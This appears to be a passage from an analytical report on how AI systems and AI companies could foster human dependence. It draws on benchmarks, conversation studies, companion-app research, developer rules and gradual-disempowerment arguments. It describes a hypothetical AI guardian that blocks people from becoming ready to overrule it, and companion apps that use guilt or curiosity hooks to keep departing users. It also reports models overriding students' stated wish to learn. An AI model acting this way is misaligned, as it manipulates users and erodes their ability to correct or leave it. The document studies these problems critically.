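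The return of wartime command to South Korea depends partly on the region being secure enough, and its long delay suggests how such a duty could fail. A guardian that judged people's readiness could always find another danger, and if it also controlled their training, it could keep them from ever qualifying. A fixed date or an independent judge would reduce this risk, though either might end protection too early. Regular exercises in which the guardian stood aside would maintain people's skills and provide better evidence of their readiness than the guardian's own assessment.

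People might never be able to handle some dangers alone, such as a virus that anyone could make at home. A protective AI could keep defending against them while people took over the decisions, much as South Korea hopes to command a force that still includes American troops.

### Dependence on a benevolent AI

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people might be unfree even under a guardian that had never held anyone back. The argument is based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. In that theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect the other's interests as the other sees them, whether or not it ever interferes. Sparrow compares people living under a friendly superintelligence to a kind owner's pets, which may roam the house only as long as the owner allows it.

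This argument does not require the guardian to have any incentive to suppress human capabilities. It would apply even if the guardian encouraged all of them except the power to overrule it. Hospitals and power stations that worked without the guardian would help people survive its failure, but would not help them stop it from doing something they opposed. To be free in Sparrow's sense, people would need to be able to stop it.

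Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for people's good and perhaps only after asking them. Pettit thinks power is compatible with freedom when the people subject to it can effectively contest its use, and Sparrow adds that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that people would have no such check on a superintelligent AI.

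The argument is weaker against an AI that cannot want to harm people, because such an AI seems to lack the capacity for arbitrary interference, whatever its physical strength. Sparrow says that an AI that could want to harm people but never will would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that human freedom could survive if the AI's design made such a wish impossible. But he doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine with such a limit would be a genuine agent. Permanently fixing its motives would also lock in any mistakes in its idea of people's interests.

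Sparrow mainly doubts that anyone could build such an AI, so the objection succeeds at least in principle. In practice, people would have to trust that the limit worked, with no way to correct the AI if it failed. An AI that could not want to harm people might also misjudge what was good for them. If it closed a laboratory for everyone's benefit, people would still have no effective way to contest the decision unless they could make it reopen the laboratory.

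Bales agrees that there is a strong case for expecting very capable AI systems to have this unused power over people, but he focuses on whether they would use it. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all, though he allows that they might sometimes have good reason to accept becoming an AI's pets. Protection from extinction would be a strong reason, but it would not justify giving a guardian power over matters people could safely manage themselves.

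## What AI companies and their products do now about users' independence

No AI system today is a guardian. People can stop using a chatbot or switch to another, so chatbots' behaviour is poor evidence of what a far more capable system would do to keep its position. Training and commercial incentives, two of the four routes to dependence in the previous section, already affect ordinary products, so chatbots' behaviour is better evidence about those.

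A product that discourages independence also differs from one whose users lose a skill through lack of practice. A sailor who relies on GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, though nobody tried to stop him from learning. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Only active discouragement resembles Washington's opposition to the headquarters at Tervuren.

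### Requests to learn and to decide

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their own future. One OpenAI model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each behaviour, and another scored the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student asked for help with a problem but did not want to be given the explanation. A reply that gave the complete solution lost seven points.

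| Behaviour tested | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with making money | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39% |
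| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, for instance as a partner or financial adviser | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out something the model needs to know | 24% |

The learning test is the most relevant to independence, because the users had said they wanted to do the thinking themselves. The typical reply explained each step and then stated the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the models to answer questions correctly. If so, giving the answer to these users was a side effect of that training.

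The test on decisions is weaker evidence because the imaginary users gave reasons, such as stress, why the model should decide for them, so a model that did was following their request. Developers' average scores on this test ranged from 60 per cent for Anthropic to 18 per cent for xAI. People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated some of the replies, the scoring model's scores matched their average ratings moderately well, and better than individual raters' ratings matched one another.

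More recent models have similar weaknesses. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns with ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. They checked for helpful behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, and separately for harmful behaviour, such as doing the student's work without teaching anything. Across all subjects, the models showed helpful behaviour in 69 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53 per cent. For learning and skills, the figures were 46 and 16 per cent, the lowest of any subject. The models supported independent reasoning less often, and encouraged dependence more often, with simulated teenagers than with adults.

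The 16 per cent figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary use, because the program playing the user had instructions to keep pushing. Reviewers judged that it put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 per cent of the conversations they sampled. A student who demands a finished essay five times will usually get one. The result is better evidence that models give in easily than that they steer people away from learning.

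### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues used Claude to classify 1.5 million real conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for three things that could leave a person disempowered: false beliefs about the world, moral judgements handed over to the AI, and important personal actions largely scripted by the AI. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of seriously distorting a person's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations daily. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent, counting both moderate and severe cases.

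About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for the exact wording of a message to a romantic partner, sent it, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted sending it, and one theme in their comments was that the message "wasn't me".

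In most of these cases the user asked Claude to take over, so these users resemble the Athenian allies who preferred paying to rowing, rather than allies whose guarantor holds them back against their wishes. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people have increasingly used chatbots as authorities on personal questions since 2023, and that younger users do so more than older ones. Its evidence includes 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people. Many of these donors had not realised how often they did this, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis.

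A developer who trains on users' approval could encourage dependence without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Ratings fell below average when users had already acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret.

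The study then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer and supplies the scores used in training. Claude produced 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering replies, and the preference model picked the best reply to each prompt. Its picks were neither much more nor much less disempowering than the average reply, so training of this kind would have left the tendency roughly unchanged. This eases the worry that such training makes models encourage dependence, but gives no assurance that developers are correcting the tendency.

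Anthropic employed two of the four researchers, and the data came from its product. This gave them access that outsiders lack, but it also makes the results hard for anyone else to check. The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

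Tens of millions of people report using AI companions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These are chatbots sold as friends, partners or confidants. Many of their makers make money from advertising or subscriptions, so they earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

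In one study, researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the departure. For example, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at a secret, or was described as grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 14 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics. Apps can evidently do without them, but one example is not enough to establish that Flourish's legal form or purpose made the difference.

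To test whether the tactics work, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults each chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants were free to leave at any point after that. Those who got the polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those told that the companion wanted to say "one more thing". All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. Curiosity and anger explained the difference, while enjoyment did not, and many people kept replying out of politeness.

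An extra minute and a half is far from dependence, and the participants were paid volunteers who had not used the chatbot before. In a later experiment in the same paper, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

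Still, these tactics are the clearest case of a current AI product acting against a user's stated wish to leave. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) classes them among "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to look after a relationship. The comparison with a guarantor is closest here, since the company gains when the user stays and the app tries to stop them from leaving. But the app can only use persuasion, and the user can delete it.

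It is less clear whether anyone designed the tactics. A company might write them into the character's instructions, or they might be a by-product of training the model on long conversations. In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest. Training that rewarded length would tend to reinforce such messages, even if the romance did not cause the length and lonely users simply talked more.

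### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models in writing not to cultivate dependence. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude not to foster reliance that is against a person's real interest, judged by whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, but it should help someone who has asked to improve their own skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and also care whether the person has other sources of it.

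In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under this section, the models should support users' connections with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

These rules are the opposite of what a guarantor seeking dependence would write, and following them could reduce use of the companies' products. It is hard to know how well the models follow them. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, though it tested models against its own code of conduct rather than the companies' rules. It gave 26 models 969 opening messages, some taken from real conversations with ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from them, and checked the replies for faults such as flattery, hooks to prolong the conversation, and offering the AI as a replacement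 for human relationships.

| Model | Release | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 14% |

Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already caused older models to fail, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday conversations. The comparison between models is more useful. xAI went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, which suggests that a developer can reduce these faults quickly. Anthropic's results barely changed during the year in which it published its constitution. That is only weak evidence of non-compliance, because some checks penalise behaviour that Anthropic permits, such as expressing something like an emotion. But across all 26 models, 63 per cent of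 the checks for offering themselves as a replacement for human relationships were failed, and both companies' rules address that fault.

A company's newer models can be worse than its older ones at keeping social boundaries. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent on this measure, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

### Contracts and restricted tools

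The way AI companies treat business customers looks more like the supply of weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' output to develop competing models. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons.

The commercial reason is that a company can train a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one, a method called distillation, and avoid much of the development cost. The safety reason is that the copy may pick up dangerous abilities without the safeguards. But the terms depend on whether the new model competes, and even a rival with excellent safeguards needs permission, so protecting sales explains the terms better than safety does.

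Such terms resemble the American rule that a buyer needs consent before passing on a fighter aircraft, because both limit what a customer may do with something it has already paid for. But they give the supplier much less control, because a customer can switch to another supplier or run a model that anyone can download, whereas an air force that has bought F-35s cannot replace them for decades. The terms also let the customer train its own staff or build a model from other data.

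Companies' control over access to their most dangerous tools is closer to a guarantor's veto. In September 2026 OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had placed the model at the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. A tool that finds flaws in a hospital's network can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal break in. A defender who relies on the full version can use it only as long as OpenAI approves, which makes it an integrated capability in the sense used for allied armies.

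OpenAI has a much stronger safety reason for this restriction than for its ban on competing models, and turning customers away costs it sales. The restriction is more like American policy on nuclear weapons than American policy on European headquarters. It also gives OpenAI influence over who can defend themselves well, whether or not OpenAI wanted it. How OpenAI treats qualified defenders would help show its motives. Caution would be enough to explain the policy if OpenAI admitted hospitals, governments and rival AI companies on the same published conditions, with an outside body to hear appeals, but not if it turned away competitors who met those conditions.

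### Dependence that nobody plans

People could lose their independence even if every company followed its own rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, even if no AI had a goal of its own and nobody decided to hold people back.

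Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government spends 10 units on schools and better-educated workers later pay 15 units more in tax, so the schools pay for themselves. If AI then takes over most skilled work, the same education might add only 3 units of tax, while the government collects far more from the owners of the AI systems. A finance minister who looked only at revenue would cut the schools. The next generation would be less able to do skilled work or judge what the AI systems were doing, and the case for schools would weaken further.

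In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues think such changes would reinforce one another across society. Companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the politics and culture that might otherwise have protected those workers. By the time people noticed, they might have lost the bargaining power to reverse the process. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, suggest an early stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If the people using AI had handed their judgement to it, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting what anyone values, even though people still appeared to be doing it.

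Pensioners are an obvious difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and their families care about them. Governments could go on educating people for similar reasons. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that no country has tried to sustain democracy when almost nobody's work matters. Neither side can cite a real example. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios, because they tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled or came in bursts, institutions might have more time to adapt, or much less.

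The chatbot studies measure conversations, but the argument concerns institutions, so they cannot settle it. Better evidence would come from what employers and governments do as AI takes over particular kinds of work. A law firm that lets AI do its junior lawyers' work saves money immediately, but in fifteen years it may have no senior lawyers who can tell whether the AI is right. If firms kept training juniors so that they had people who could check the AI, that would count against the argument. If they stopped, and nobody else paid for the training, their clients would come to depend on AI even though no company had intended it.
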